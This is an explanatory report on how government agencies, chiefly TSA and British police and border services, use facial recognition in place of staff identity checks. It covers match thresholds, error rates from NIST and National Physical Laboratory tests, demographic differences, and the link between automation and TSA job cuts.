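# Government use of facial recognition in place of staff identity checks, and how it is overseen

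## What does facial recognition do when it takes over an identity check?

Facial recognition is software that measures how similar two images of faces are. Government agencies use it to check whether a traveller is the person in the passport, spot people wanted by the police in crowds, identify people without papers, and check whether an applicant for an online account is the person on the driving licence. Officers and clerks used to make these checks by eye. In some of these tasks, an official still makes the decision with help from the software. In others, the software has replaced the official, and a person steps in only when it finds no match.

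Research on facial recognition began in the 1960s with programs that could recognise up to ten faces, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Early programs measured facial landmarks that engineers had chosen by hand. According to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), by Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, facial recognition was not accurate enough for governments' needs until developers turned to neural networks, which learn what to measure from large sets of example photos.

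### One check, step by step

By April 2025, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, had placed more than 2,100 face-matching devices at over 250 airports. These figures come from *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), a staff report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog.

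1. The traveller presents a passport or driving licence. The device reads the document, including its photo, and a camera photographs the traveller. Bad light, movement or an awkward angle can spoil the picture, an error that TSA calls a "failure to acquire".
2. Software finds the face in each image and extracts it from the background.
3. The software converts each face into a template, a mathematical representation of its features. Each vendor builds templates in its own way, so one vendor's templates are useless to another's software.
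4. The software compares the two templates and produces a similarity score.
5. It checks the score against a threshold. A score above the threshold counts as a match, and a score below it counts as no match.
6. After a match, the traveller can go on to the security screening. If there is no match, the TSA officer compares the traveller with the document by eye and may still let the traveller through. The device deletes the photo and the document data within seconds.

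TSA officers do the same manual comparison for anyone who declines the photo. Every system that can fail to recognise someone needs a fallback check like this.

Developers train the software on a very large set of photo pairs, each labelled to show whether the two photos are of the same person. The program predicts whether the photos match, compares its prediction with the label and adjusts its internal weights, repeatedly, until it performs well enough. The resulting templates are abstract, so an officer who doubts a match cannot tell from them why the software matched the photos and has to go back to the photos themselves.

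Scores are easy to misread too. According to the UK Parliament's science office, POST, some British police systems run at a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another product on the British market has run at 55. A score has meaning only for the algorithm that produced it, and only once someone has measured how often that algorithm makes mistakes at that score. Neither number is a probability, so a score of 0.6 does not mean there is a 60 per cent chance that the two faces belong to one person.

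### Verification, identification and watchlist search

Verification, which engineers also call one-to-one matching, compares a live face with one reference photo to test whether a person is who they claim to be. Examples are the TSA check and the gates at British airports that compare returning travellers with their passport photos.

Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches for a face in a gallery of stored photos to find out who the person is. In 2025, TSA was testing it at ten US airports on passengers who had enrolled in a trusted-traveller programme and opted in. They show no document. Instead, the camera sends their photo to a service run by US Customs and Border Protection, which searches a gallery of the participating passengers due at that airport that day.

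Because nobody has claimed an identity, the software has to score the new face against every photo in the gallery. Depending on its configuration, it may return the single best match above the threshold, if any, or a list of everyone above it. Some systems have no threshold. PCLOB gives the example of an FBI photo database that returns the closest faces however low their scores.

A watchlist search tries to identify a person by comparing their face with a gallery of people an agency wants to find or stop. British police do this with live facial recognition. They park a van with a camera on a street, and software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.

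The airport gallery and the police watchlist differ in who the agency expects to find there. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls it positive identification when the person should be in the gallery, like an employee at an office door, and negative identification when the person should not be, as with a casino's list of compulsive gamblers. The result that needs explaining is a failure to match at the office door but a match on the street, so an innocent person wants the airport software to recognise them and the police software not to match them.

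### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A false match occurs when the system treats two different people as the same person. A false non-match occurs when it fails to recognise that two images show the same person. Technical papers often call them false positives and false negatives.

Both errors arise because the scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlap. Two photos of one person mostly score high, but ageing, new glasses or poor light can lower the score. Photos of two different people mostly score low, but some strangers look alike, and identical twins can fool both software and human reviewers. Wherever the agency sets the threshold within the overlap, some pairs will be misclassified. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that score above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that score below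 it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but adds false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better algorithm or better photos can reduce both at once.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, measured this trade-off in the software that British police use to search custody photos. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes its tests, which used photos of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 custody images. Testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photo was in the gallery and 3,914 after removing the volunteer's photo, so any face returned in the second set was a false match.

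| Threshold | Right person found, when in the gallery | Wrong person returned, when not in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The trade-off between removing false matches and losing correct results changes as the threshold rises. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 removed more than nine tenths of the false matches and lost less than one correct result in a hundred. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 removed the last 0.2 per cent and lost more than five correct results in a hundred. These were mostly sharp, frontal photos, and the trade-off would be worse for police using a still from a shop camera.

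Live cameras show the same pattern. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on video of the same volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 45, it recognised volunteers on 93.8 per cent of their walks when they were on the watchlist, and raised false alerts on 1.2 per cent when they were not. Raising the threshold to 63 eliminated the false alerts but reduced recognition to 83.1 per cent. The watchlist held 180,000 images, far more than police have used on the street, and a shorter list produces fewer false alerts.

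An agency cannot use the same match threshold for verification and identification. Identification searches a gallery of photos, and each photo gives the software another chance to err. As Edakoth and colleagues point out, identification therefore needs a higher threshold than verification to keep the risk of a false match the same.

Testing cannot determine where to set the threshold. PCLOB calls the choice "a discretionary policy decision". The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, similarly says in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that the police must decide what balance is right in the circumstances, taking into account their duty to treat people equally.

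The number of leads police get from facial recognition depends heavily on the match threshold. In 2024, Britain's national council of police chiefs ordered a higher threshold for searches of custody photos, to reduce bias in the results. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The forces' count of leads would have included matches to the wrong person as well as to the offender, so the drop doesn't show how many correct leads were lost.

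### Who bears each error

At an airport checkpoint, a false match lets an impostor through, which puts other passengers and the public at risk but goes unnoticed by honest travellers. A false non-match makes an honest traveller wait for an officer and perhaps miss a flight. Beth Williams, the only sitting member of PCLOB when its staff issued their report, concluded that TSA's one-to-one system affects civil liberties almost entirely through false non-matches.

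Remote checks distribute errors in the same way, but the stakes are higher for the person. If the software does not recognise a claimant, they cannot open the account through which a benefit is paid. A false match lets a thief open an account in someone else's name, and the victim may not find out until much later.

Scanning people on the street reverses who is harmed by each type of error. A false match can send an officer towards a passer-by who has done nothing, while a false non-match lets a wanted person walk on and perhaps harm someone else. The National Physical Laboratory judges that false alerts generally matter more than missed identifications to the people being scanned. It also notes that a false alert can harm the person on the watchlist, who may be recorded as having been there when they were somewhere else.

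If police search custody photos for an unknown robber's face and the software returns the wrong man, the error harms him rather than the robber. He becomes a possible suspect, as the National Physical Laboratory notes, even though he never came near the camera that filmed the robber.

A strict threshold is therefore safer in some uses than in others. It protects passers-by and people in the custody gallery from false matches, but it also locks out more claimants. The agency that sets the threshold usually does not suffer the worst effects of the resulting errors.

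### Four degrees of delegation

Agencies also choose how much of the decision to leave to the software. Edakoth and colleagues explain that researchers divide a biometric check into capture, processing, storage, comparison and decision, and that an agency can automate each step to a different extent. How far it automates the comparison and the decision matters most for oversight.

In the lightest form of delegation, an officer decides with the software's help. British police work this way when they search custody photos after a crime. The software narrows some 19 million images, more than any officer could search by hand, to a short, ranked list of the most similar faces. A trained operator decides whether any of them is the person in the search picture, and an investigating officer then looks again and seeks other evidence. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test of this software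 describes the results as intelligence, not evidence.

In the next degree, an officer reviews every match, as with live facial recognition in Britain. When a score passes the threshold, the software sends an alert with the camera image and the watchlist photo, and an officer compares the two before deciding whether to approach the person. The officer can catch a false match, but a false non-match produces no alert, so the wanted person passes without being checked.

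A British passport gate opens automatically if the traveller's face matches and the other checks are clear, so an officer sees only the travellers it rejects. Travellers whom the software does not recognise go to a Border Force officer, according to Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates*. So do people with other problems, such as a missing digital travel permission, according to the government's page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*. The officer can correct the software when it wrongly rejects a traveller's face, but an impostor who passes the face check may never meet an officer. TSA's one-to-one check handles faces the same way, although an officer stands beside the device.

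An officer at a manual desk looks at every traveller, while an officer behind the eGates looks at the people the gates have turned away. *Border Force letter about eGates*, by Dann, the chief operating officer of Border Force, tells travellers that the gates and the desks are "two methods of conducting the same process", but this is only half true of how faces are compared.

In the fullest form of delegation, no officer is present. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US General Services Administration, which runs the government sign-in service login.gov, has tested software that compares a live image of an applicant, taken at home, with the photo on a government identity card. If the software finds no match, no officer is there to check the card and approve the applicant, so any fallback check has to happen later and by another route.

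Officials and vendors often answer worries about errors by promising "a human in the loop". The phrase can refer to the operator who picks from a list, the officer who checks each alert or the officer who receives rejected travellers, and each can correct different errors. A reviewer of street alerts can prevent wrongful stops but cannot catch suspects the system missed. An officer behind a passport gate can admit honest travellers it rejected, but can do nothing about impostors it has let in. The value of human review therefore depends on which results reach a person, and whether they do so before anyone acts on them. Even then, the reviewer may agree with the mistake. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained reviewers accepted about a fifth of the hardest false matches.

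## Which staff tasks have agencies handed over, and why?

Officers at US airport checkpoints used to take each passenger's identity document, judge whether it was genuine, compare the photo with the passenger's face and send the passenger to the right screening lane. TSA has passed much of that work to machines. It publishes enough about its budget and workforce to test how far the machines have replaced officers.

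### From the officer's desk to the automated gate

The most common machine is TSA's CAT-2, the document scanner with a camera described above. Besides matching faces, it checks that the document is authentic and meets the federal REAL ID standard, confirms the reservation, and retrieves the result of the government's pre-flight vetting, according to Biometric Update's *Smart glasses and the new DHS surveillance budget*.

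The scanner has changed the TSA officer's job but not eliminated it. According to TSA's page about the technology, officers still direct every passenger to standard screening, enhanced screening or PreCheck, a lighter form of screening for travellers the agency has vetted in advance. They also deal with passengers who decline the photo and those under 18, whom TSA does not photograph.

Touchless ID, the identification search described above, removes the need to show a document. Karp's *TSA Expanding Touchless Facial Recognition To 65 Airports* reports that it had reached 15 airports by January 2026, when TSA announced that it would add another 50 that spring. To use it, a passenger must belong to PreCheck, upload a passport to a profile with one of five large airlines and opt in. The gallery contains photos the government already holds from passports, visas and border programmes.

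Passengers in these lanes must still carry physical identification, and an officer may ask to see it. If the officer does not ask, nobody at the checkpoint compares the passenger's face with a document, so the officer is unlikely to notice if the software matches the wrong person.

Automated gates also let passengers bypass the TSA officer's desk. CLEAR, a company that sells its members a faster route through airport security, tested gates with TSA at three airports in 2025. By November 2026 it had installed them at 53, according to *Clear expands security e-gates to 53 airports nationally* (Cudahy, 2026). The gate compares a live image of the member with the identity document and boarding pass. CLEAR says this takes less than five seconds. The member then goes straight to the officers who screen passengers and bags.

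TSA keeps control of gate activation, security vetting and the enforcement of federal rules, according to Biometric Update's *Clear rolls out biometric eGates at MIA ahead of 2026 World Cup*. It does this through rules and computer systems, and no officer at the desk looks at a Clear member's face when a gate accepts them.

TSA began testing its own gates in May 2026, in eight PreCheck lanes at Charlotte, North Carolina. Passengers there scan their own licence or passport and look into a camera. At Newark, where tests began around the start of September, the gates serve United Airlines passengers who use Touchless ID. Passengers step into a booth for a photo, and the gates usually open within seconds. Passengers can get through without showing a document or speaking to an officer, according to The Points Guy's *TSA brings new 'e-gates' to Newark*.

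Officers stay near the gates to help passengers and make sure that only cleared travellers pass. TSA told ABC News that officers from the identity desks move to other parts of the checkpoint (*New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time*, 2026). Kiosk Marketplace reported that, according to officials, the gates do not replace security personnel. Neither statement included the number of officers before and after the change, so the evidence for redeployment is the agency's own account.

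In its 2027 budget request, TSA plans for the gates to match a live photo of each passenger against a gallery of everyone travelling through the airport that day, so that passengers would eventually need no document. Touchless ID already does this for people who have signed up. A larger gallery would raise the risk of a false match.

### What the budget request says about jobs

In April 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to fund 8,385 fewer TSA positions in the 2027 fiscal year, and requested $41 million for scanners and $20 million for automated gates. The scanner money would buy 700 more machines, for a total of 2,929, and move full deployment from 2042 to 2029. Airlines had complained about the 2042 date. Sununu (2026) told a House hearing on behalf of the largest US carriers that only a lack of money prevented a faster schedule (*TSA Modernization*).

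The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, gives reasons other than replacing officers with cameras for most of the cuts. The table combines position counts from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *TSA proposes over 8,000 job cuts to Congress in new budget* with staffing figures from DHS's *Homeland Security Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Overview*. A full-time equivalent is 2,080 hours of work a year.

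| Reason for the cut | Positions | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Private screening at small airports | 4,528 | 4,528 |
| Airports take over exit lanes | 836 | 836 |
| "Efficiency" in the screening workforce | 1,626 | 3,515 |
| "Reshaping" of other staff | 1,347 | 511 |
| Other changes | 48 | 49 |
| Total | 8,385 | 9,439 |

More than half the positions would be cut because of privatisation. DHS wants to make small airports join the Screening Partnership Program, in which TSA pays a company to screen passengers under the agency's supervision. Only 20 airports take part now. The work would continue under a different employer. Correa (2026), a Democratic member of the House, points out that contractors must keep roughly the same staffing levels as TSA. The agency expected to save $529.3 million on its own operations and asked for an extra $477.3 million to pay the contractors, a net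 saving of $52 million.

Another 836 positions belong to officers who guard exit lanes, the passages through which arriving passengers leave the secure area. DHS wants airports to take over this duty. Some airports have machines ready for it. Chris McLaughlin, the chief executive of Dallas Fort Worth airport, told the same House hearing that it was replacing its staffed exit lanes with technology and would have 51 such exits. But TSA's saving comes from handing the duty to airports, whether they use guards or machines.

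The remaining 1,626 positions come under "efficiency". DHS describes this as optimising "current onboard" officer numbers and reallocating resources, and does not name any machine that would do the officers' work. The cut in full-time equivalents is more than twice the cut in positions, so TSA would also fund fewer hours in the posts it keeps, or leave some of them vacant for part of the year. The "reshaping" cut removes posts among other staff that DHS considers redundant.

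The one purchase DHS links to lower staffing needs is a $31 million baggage-screening system that would let officers examine X-ray images from other lanes or elsewhere in the airport. The department justifies the face-matching scanners and gates on grounds of security, passenger flow and convenience. It attributes 4,528 position cuts to privatisation, 836 to exit lanes and none to facial recognition. Automation may account for some of the "efficiency" cut, but DHS gives no figure for its share.

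The Congressional Research Service's summary gives a smaller reduction of 5,364 positions, which equals the sum of the private-screening and exit-lane cuts. The total of 8,385 comes from TSA's comparison with its 2026 funding.

The House Appropriations Committee has treated the machines and the job cuts separately. In June 2026, it released a report on a bill that funded the scanners and gates in full but rejected compulsory private screening and kept TSA officers at the exit lanes. The committee also told TSA to look for savings from, among other things, technologies that reduce the need for staff, according to an *Airport Alert* (2026) from the American Association of Airport Executives. DHS had not made that link between technology and staff numbers for face matching.

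### Why TSA wants the machines

TSA's main practical argument for self-service ID checks is passenger volume. It screened 906.7 million passengers in 2025, as its acting head told Congress (McNeill (2026), in *Oversight Hearing*), and a record 3.1 million on a single day that November. Airports have limited room for more lanes. Charlotte's airport, which handles about 35,000 passengers a day, asked TSA for self-service ID gates after expanding its terminal lobby. The gates speed up screening without new lanes, according to Axios' *Self-service TSA ID checks underway at Charlotte airport* (2026).

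The measured gain in speed is small. TSA found that the Charlotte gates saved an average of about three seconds per passenger, or five minutes for every hundred, according to The Points Guy's *TSA trials 'e-gates' security setup at major East Coast hub*. DHS expects gates to "double passenger throughput". Saving three seconds would double the flow through a lane only if the ordinary check took about six seconds. An airport could also increase throughput by fitting more gates into the space than it had desks. Passengers would get through sooner only if the bag and body searches behind the gates could keep up.

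Saving passengers time is different from saving officers time. A gate that is no faster than a desk could still free an officer if one person can watch several gates. The Points Guy reports that TSA hopes self-service will free officers for other security duties. The three-second figure cannot show whether this has happened.

The other main reason is preventing fraud. TSA calls false documents and impostors an emerging threat, and DHS promises that the gates will improve "imposter defense". The argument is plausible, because comparing unfamiliar faces is hard and staff get tired doing it all day, which isn't a problem for a scanner. But the benefit depends on how accurate the software is and how well the machine detects forged documents. DHS's inspector general has covertly tested checkpoints with fraudulent identification, but the details are not public, according to Biometric Update's *DHS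 watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*.

TSA presents the change as modest, saying that facial recognition is "solely used to automate the current manual ID credential checking process". This is a fair description of the scanner, where an officer stands nearby and can overrule the result, but it fits the gates less well. At the gates, TSA still decides who may pass, but mostly in advance, when it sets the rules for vetting and matching. An officer judges the individual face only if something goes wrong or the passenger declines the photo.

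### Staff losses and the union's objections

TSA was also losing officers for reasons unrelated to technology. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, officers worked 43 days without pay. About 1,110 left in those two months, over 25 per cent more than in the same months of 2024, according to McNeill.

A second shutdown, limited to DHS, began in February 2026 and lasted about 75 days. By mid-March, 11 per cent of officers nationwide were failing to report for work, up from a normal level of under 2 per cent, and waits at some airports exceeded four and a half hours. These figures come from Everett Kelley, president of the American Federation of Government Employees, which represents more than 45,000 TSA officers. Citing TSA, he said 1,000 or more officers quit during the second shutdown. Sununu estimated over 1,500.

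That April, McNeill told a House subcommittee that officer attrition was nearing 25 per cent and that hiring and training a replacement takes four to six months, according to AAAE's *Hearing Report* (2026). Kelley puts attrition at 8.6 per cent in 2024, after a pay rise and a new union contract.

Shortages on this scale make gates that need fewer officers more attractive, but they are not why TSA started using them, since it was already testing gates with CLEAR by August 2025, before either shutdown. The losses also make the effect of automation hard to measure. If many officers leave, an agency can reduce its workforce without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those whose posts a machine now covers.

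Kelley sees the budget request as an attempt to dismantle the federal workforce. He told the House hearing that the promised efficiency "means fewer officers, longer lines, and weaker security". He argues that experienced officers detect threats that new recruits miss, so a stable workforce improves security. He points to the years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when private companies ran screening and paid at or near the minimum wage, and annual staff turnover at major airports often exceeded 100%.

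Kelley mainly criticises privatisation, and his historical evidence of low pay and high turnover under contractors has little bearing on whether software can match a face to a passport. His point about experience does apply to automation. An officer who looks at every passenger may notice nervousness or an odd answer, which a face-matching gate does not measure. Kelley gives no figures on how often officers at the identity desk catch threats this way.

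DHS counts private screening separately from technology, but the two overlap at the CLEAR gates, which a private company operates. In its *Industry Day Notice* (2026), TSA told suppliers that it envisaged putting gates at the document-checking post through partnerships with industry. Kelley also described a plan called TSA Gold+, under which contractors would manage both the screening staff and their machines while TSA supervised.

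Homeland Security Secretary Mullin told senators that the 2027 budget would set TSA "on the path to privatization", with an emphasis on oversight, policy and technology. If that happens, the question will be how much TSA can see of a contractor's work at the gate, rather than what its own officers still do there.

### Passports, visas and borders

The US State Department, which issues passports and visas, uses facial recognition on a larger scale than most agencies. It estimates that it runs 180 million searches a year. A search compares an applicant's new photo with those already on file, which can reveal that the person has applied before under another name. Clerks could never have compared each new photo with the whole collection by eye, so much of this use adds a check that staff did not make before. The staff work it affects is examining the possible matches.

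Border gates come closer to replacing a task that officers did for every traveller. In Britain, as described above, the officers behind the eGates deal mainly with people the gates have rejected. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, replaces the stamp in a short-stay visitor's passport with an electronic record that includes a facial image and fingerprints. Visitors have to register these details on their first trip, either at a desk or with the help of a kiosk, so the system adds work for border staff before later automated checks can reduce it.

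US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses cameras to compare the faces of air passengers leaving the country with photos the government holds. The system returns either a match or a prompt for a manual check. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, CBP had confirmed 73.7 million of 142.4 million departing travellers this way, or about 52 per cent. It aims for 60 per cent in 2027.

CBP now has difficulty paying for the system. Revenue from the fees that support it fell from $35.9 million in 2020 to $12.8 million in 2025, according to Biometric Update, which cites the agency's budget documents. CBP warned that it might be unable to fix software defects or install security updates. If revenue stays low, the agency may have to return to slower manual checks by officers.

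An agency can return to identity checks by staff only if it still has officers who can do them. CBP is hiring, with money from a 2025 law for 5,000 new officers, according to AAAE's *Airport Alert* (2026) on the budget request. It has not cut its workforce to pay for cameras.

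## How accurate are the systems, in tests and at work?

When both work from clear, front-facing photos, the best face-matching software makes fewer mistakes than officers do by eye. Weaker software, poor photos and very large galleries reduce that advantage. Most published figures measure how well the software recognises honest people, and far fewer measure how well it stops impostors.

### How NIST tests the software

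NIST regularly runs public tests of face-matching algorithms, and developers from any country can enter for free. It tests each algorithm on large photo collections that the developers never see, without examining how the algorithm works. A good result does not amount to certification, according to *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk by Grother of NIST. Developers must do well at verification before NIST will test their identification software, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019).

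In the verification tests, each algorithm scores pairs of photos of the same person and pairs of photos of different people of the same sex. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that a chosen share of the different-person pairs, such as one in 100,000, would match. It then counts the false non-matches, which are same-person pairs that score below the threshold. Because the thresholds give every algorithm the same false match rate, NIST can rank them by false non-matches alone.

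The table shows results as of 19 October 2026, taken from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary of NIST's data by a company that competes in the tests. NIST lists one algorithm from each of 451 developers. The median is the middle result among the algorithms with a score for that type of photo.

| Photos compared | False match rate | False non-matches, best algorithm | False non-matches, median |
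|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots, 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border photo, head angles 45° or more apart | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

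The visa photos are mostly sharp and show the face from the front. Border staff took the border photos with webcams, often in a hurry and sometimes against strong background light. The kiosk photos come from unattended machines. Many show a face tilted downwards, some cut off part of the face, and some have other people in the background.

With a visa photo and a border photo, the best algorithm fails to recognise about one traveller in 700. With kiosk photos it fails on one in 30, and the median algorithm on one in eight, even though NIST allowed ten times as many false matches in that test. An agency that replaces a staffed desk with a kiosk loses the person who aims the camera and tells the traveller where to stand, so it needs a machine that can do those tasks too.

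Accuracy depends about as much on the choice of product as on the photo. When comparing two border photos, the median algorithm misses 17 times as many people as the best one. Rankings also change with the type of photo. In the March 2026 results, an algorithm from the US company ROC came fourth on mugshots and fourteenth on faces at a sharp angle, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

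### TSA's figures

PCLOB's staff reviewed NIST's results for the two algorithms TSA uses and found both among the best NIST had tested. The one-to-one algorithm, made by IDEMIA, had a false match rate of 0.001 per cent or less and a false non-match rate below 1 per cent. In the tests most like an airport checkpoint, the version IDEMIA submitted in August 2024 failed to recognise between 0.18 and 0.77 per cent of people.

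For the one-to-many algorithm, the false match rate was 0.3 per cent and the false non-match rate was between 0.07 and 4.4 per cent. The false match rate is 300 times the one-to-one rate, but the two are not directly comparable because NIST's one-to-many rate is a share of searches, each covering a whole gallery, rather than a share of pairs. The highest false non-match rate is more than 60 times the lowest. Judging by the verification results, poorer photos could easily cause a difference that large.

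DHS has also tested the systems on people. In February 2024, TSA and the department's science directorate found that the one-to-one devices captured a usable photo more than 99 per cent of the time, and that the software matched faces correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. That autumn, they reported that one-to-many matching was also more than 99 per cent accurate, based on staged tests and airport data.

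TSA checks about 2.5 million travellers a day. If all of them used the cameras and the success rate was 99 per cent, officers would still have to check about 25,000 people a day by eye.

PCLOB nevertheless noted that neither TSA nor independent researchers had assessed how well the system works as deployed. TSA could collect the missing figures on false non-matches fairly easily, because officers see every traveller the software rejects.

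Laboratory results also go out of date, and newer software is usually more accurate. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of NIST's identification tests, including a search of 12 million people's mugshots. It said it had cut errors in searches with visa and border photos by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. A checkpoint gets that improvement only when the agency installs the new version.

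### Differences by age, sex and race

An algorithm with a low average error rate can still fail some groups more often than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces false matches and false non-matches to different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on the photography. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. An agency can reduce these errors with better lighting and an adjustable camera.

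False match rates differ between groups even when the photos are excellent. The software may give pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another, for example because its developer trained it on too few faces from the first group. If the system uses the same threshold for everyone, it then wrongly matches more strangers from the first group. In 2019, NIST found that the gaps between groups were much larger for false matches than for false non-matches.

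According to PCLOB, TSA's one-to-one algorithm had an average false non-match rate of 0.19 per cent, and the group with the highest rate had 0.21 per cent. That is two more failures than average in every 10,000 checks.

The gap in false matches is harder to dismiss. PCLOB puts the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates at about 0.1 percentage points, the smallest that NIST had measured for any algorithm. That is one comparison in 1,000, but 100 times the overall rate of 0.001 per cent. These two figures are only roughly comparable, because NIST's demographic tests pair people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are more likely to look alike than two people picked at random, though an impostor would also try to use the passport of someone similar.

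Grother shows how much the false match rate depends on where the two people being compared were born. Set to a single threshold and tested on men aged 20 to 35, another company's verification algorithm falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons. For two men born in Ghana, the rate was about once in 1,550, or 15 times as high. For one man born in each country, it was about one in a million.

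The gap can be wider still in searches. One identification algorithm produced a false match in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 searches for East European men, a roughly 80-fold difference. The threshold used should give a false match in one search in 500, so an agency that relied on that figure would have badly underestimated the errors for East Asian women. Other algorithms did much better, so agencies have reason to ask for results by group before they buy.

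Age also affects accuracy. Grother reports that searches are most accurate for people between 30 and 60. He gives results for an algorithm from Clearview AI that searched 1.6 million photos from airport arrivals for people photographed ten years earlier. It missed 15.5 per cent of the girls and 22.3 per cent of the boys who were first photographed as young teenagers. Among adults, it missed women more often than men.

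Tests with live volunteers have also found differences between demographic groups. In a 2023 DHS-sponsored study of 158 systems, described by the Congressional Research Service, 99 per cent of the systems gave higher similarity scores to lighter-skinned people and 74 per cent gave lower scores to women. A lower score causes an error only if it falls below the threshold for a match, so these percentages are not error rates.

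A 2025 study, also sponsored by DHS, found that some systems can fail before matching, when they try to detect a face. In some realistic tests, systems that relied on older, non-proprietary methods detected a face for 99.7 per cent of lighter-skinned people but only about 76 per cent of darker-skinned people. Software that detects no face cannot produce a score, so a test of matching alone would miss this problem. TSA's devices seem to avoid it, since DHS found that neither photo capture nor one-to-one matching varied by age, gender, race or skin tone.

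### How well officers do unaided

The rates above should be compared with those of the officers whose work the software takes over. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested staff at the passport office in Sydney, whose job includes comparing applicants with their photos. Thirty officers sat at their desks while students came up one at a time and handed over a numbered card. The officer typed the number into a laptop, which showed either the student's own photo or one of another student who looked similar. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photo matched. The students did not know which photo was on the screen, so their behaviour could not reveal the answer.

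The officers rejected 6 per cent of the genuine photos and accepted 14 per cent of the false ones. The task was easier than real work because the genuine photos were only a few days old and the researchers had to pick each lookalike from just 17 students of the same sex. Someone looking for a passport to borrow could choose from many more people.

Older photos were harder to match. Two years later, the team asked 27 officers and 38 untrained students to compare new photos of the same volunteers with either the earlier test photos or the photos on the volunteers' official identity documents. With no time limit, participants recognised only 70.9 per cent of the same-person pairs and wrongly accepted about one in ten different-person pairs. The officers took longer than the students but were no more accurate overall.

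Length of service did not predict officers' accuracy in any of the three tests. On a standard test of face matching, officers averaged 79.2 per cent and the general public 81.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. White and colleagues suggest that officers fail to learn because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. Individual officers' scores ranged from below 70 per cent to 100 per cent, so an agency could gain more by selecting people who are good at the task than by keeping staff in the job for longer.

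PCLOB cites research showing that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than those of other races. Officers and software therefore both make more errors with some groups than with others, and a fair comparison would measure these differences in both.

Grother thinks software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the person is tired, rushed or untrained. He thinks people are better with faces they know well and with twins, provided the photos are good. People can also rule out a match by spotting a small feature that appears in only one of the photos.

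PCLOB likewise concludes that software is very likely more accurate than officers under checkpoint conditions, though it acknowledges that TSA has never tested the two side by side. The evidence supports that conclusion but does not show how large the software's advantage is. The officers' 14 per cent and the algorithm's 0.001 per cent are not comparable, because the officers faced chosen lookalikes and the algorithm mostly faced random strangers. False non-matches allow a somewhat fairer comparison. The officers turned away 6 per cent of genuine applicants with very recent photos, while TSA's algorithm wrongly rejects less than 1 per cent in NIST's tests. The next section covers how officers perform when they see the software's answer first.

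### What a large gallery does to the error rate

A false match rate that is harmless in verification can make identification unusable. Suppose that software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*. The chance that it correctly keeps them apart is 1 − *f*. If it searches a gallery of *N* photos, none of which shows the person it is looking for, the chance that it gets every comparison right is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

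1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

The table works this out for two rates. One in 100,000 is the upper limit that NIST measured for TSA's one-to-one algorithm.

| Photos in the gallery | Chance of a false match, *f* = 1 in a million | Chance of a false match, *f* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

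In small galleries, the risk of a false match grows almost in proportion to the number of photos. With a million photos and a false match rate of one in a million, the software will produce one false match per search on average. Because some searches produce two or more and others none, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent rather than 100.

TSA plans to search a gallery of everyone travelling through an airport that day. About 35,000 passengers a day go through the security checkpoints at Charlotte's airport. With a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, someone who was not in a gallery of that size would have a 3.4 per cent chance of matching a stranger, compared with 0.1 per cent in a gallery of 1,000. A higher threshold would reduce this risk but add false non-matches.

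The formula can also be used to calculate the false match rate per comparison from the rate per search. At a threshold of 0.80, the British police software described earlier returned a wrong face in 2.7 per cent of searches of 180,000 images. That implies a false match about once in every 6.6 million comparisons, so even a very low rate per comparison can give police a wrong face in one search in 37.

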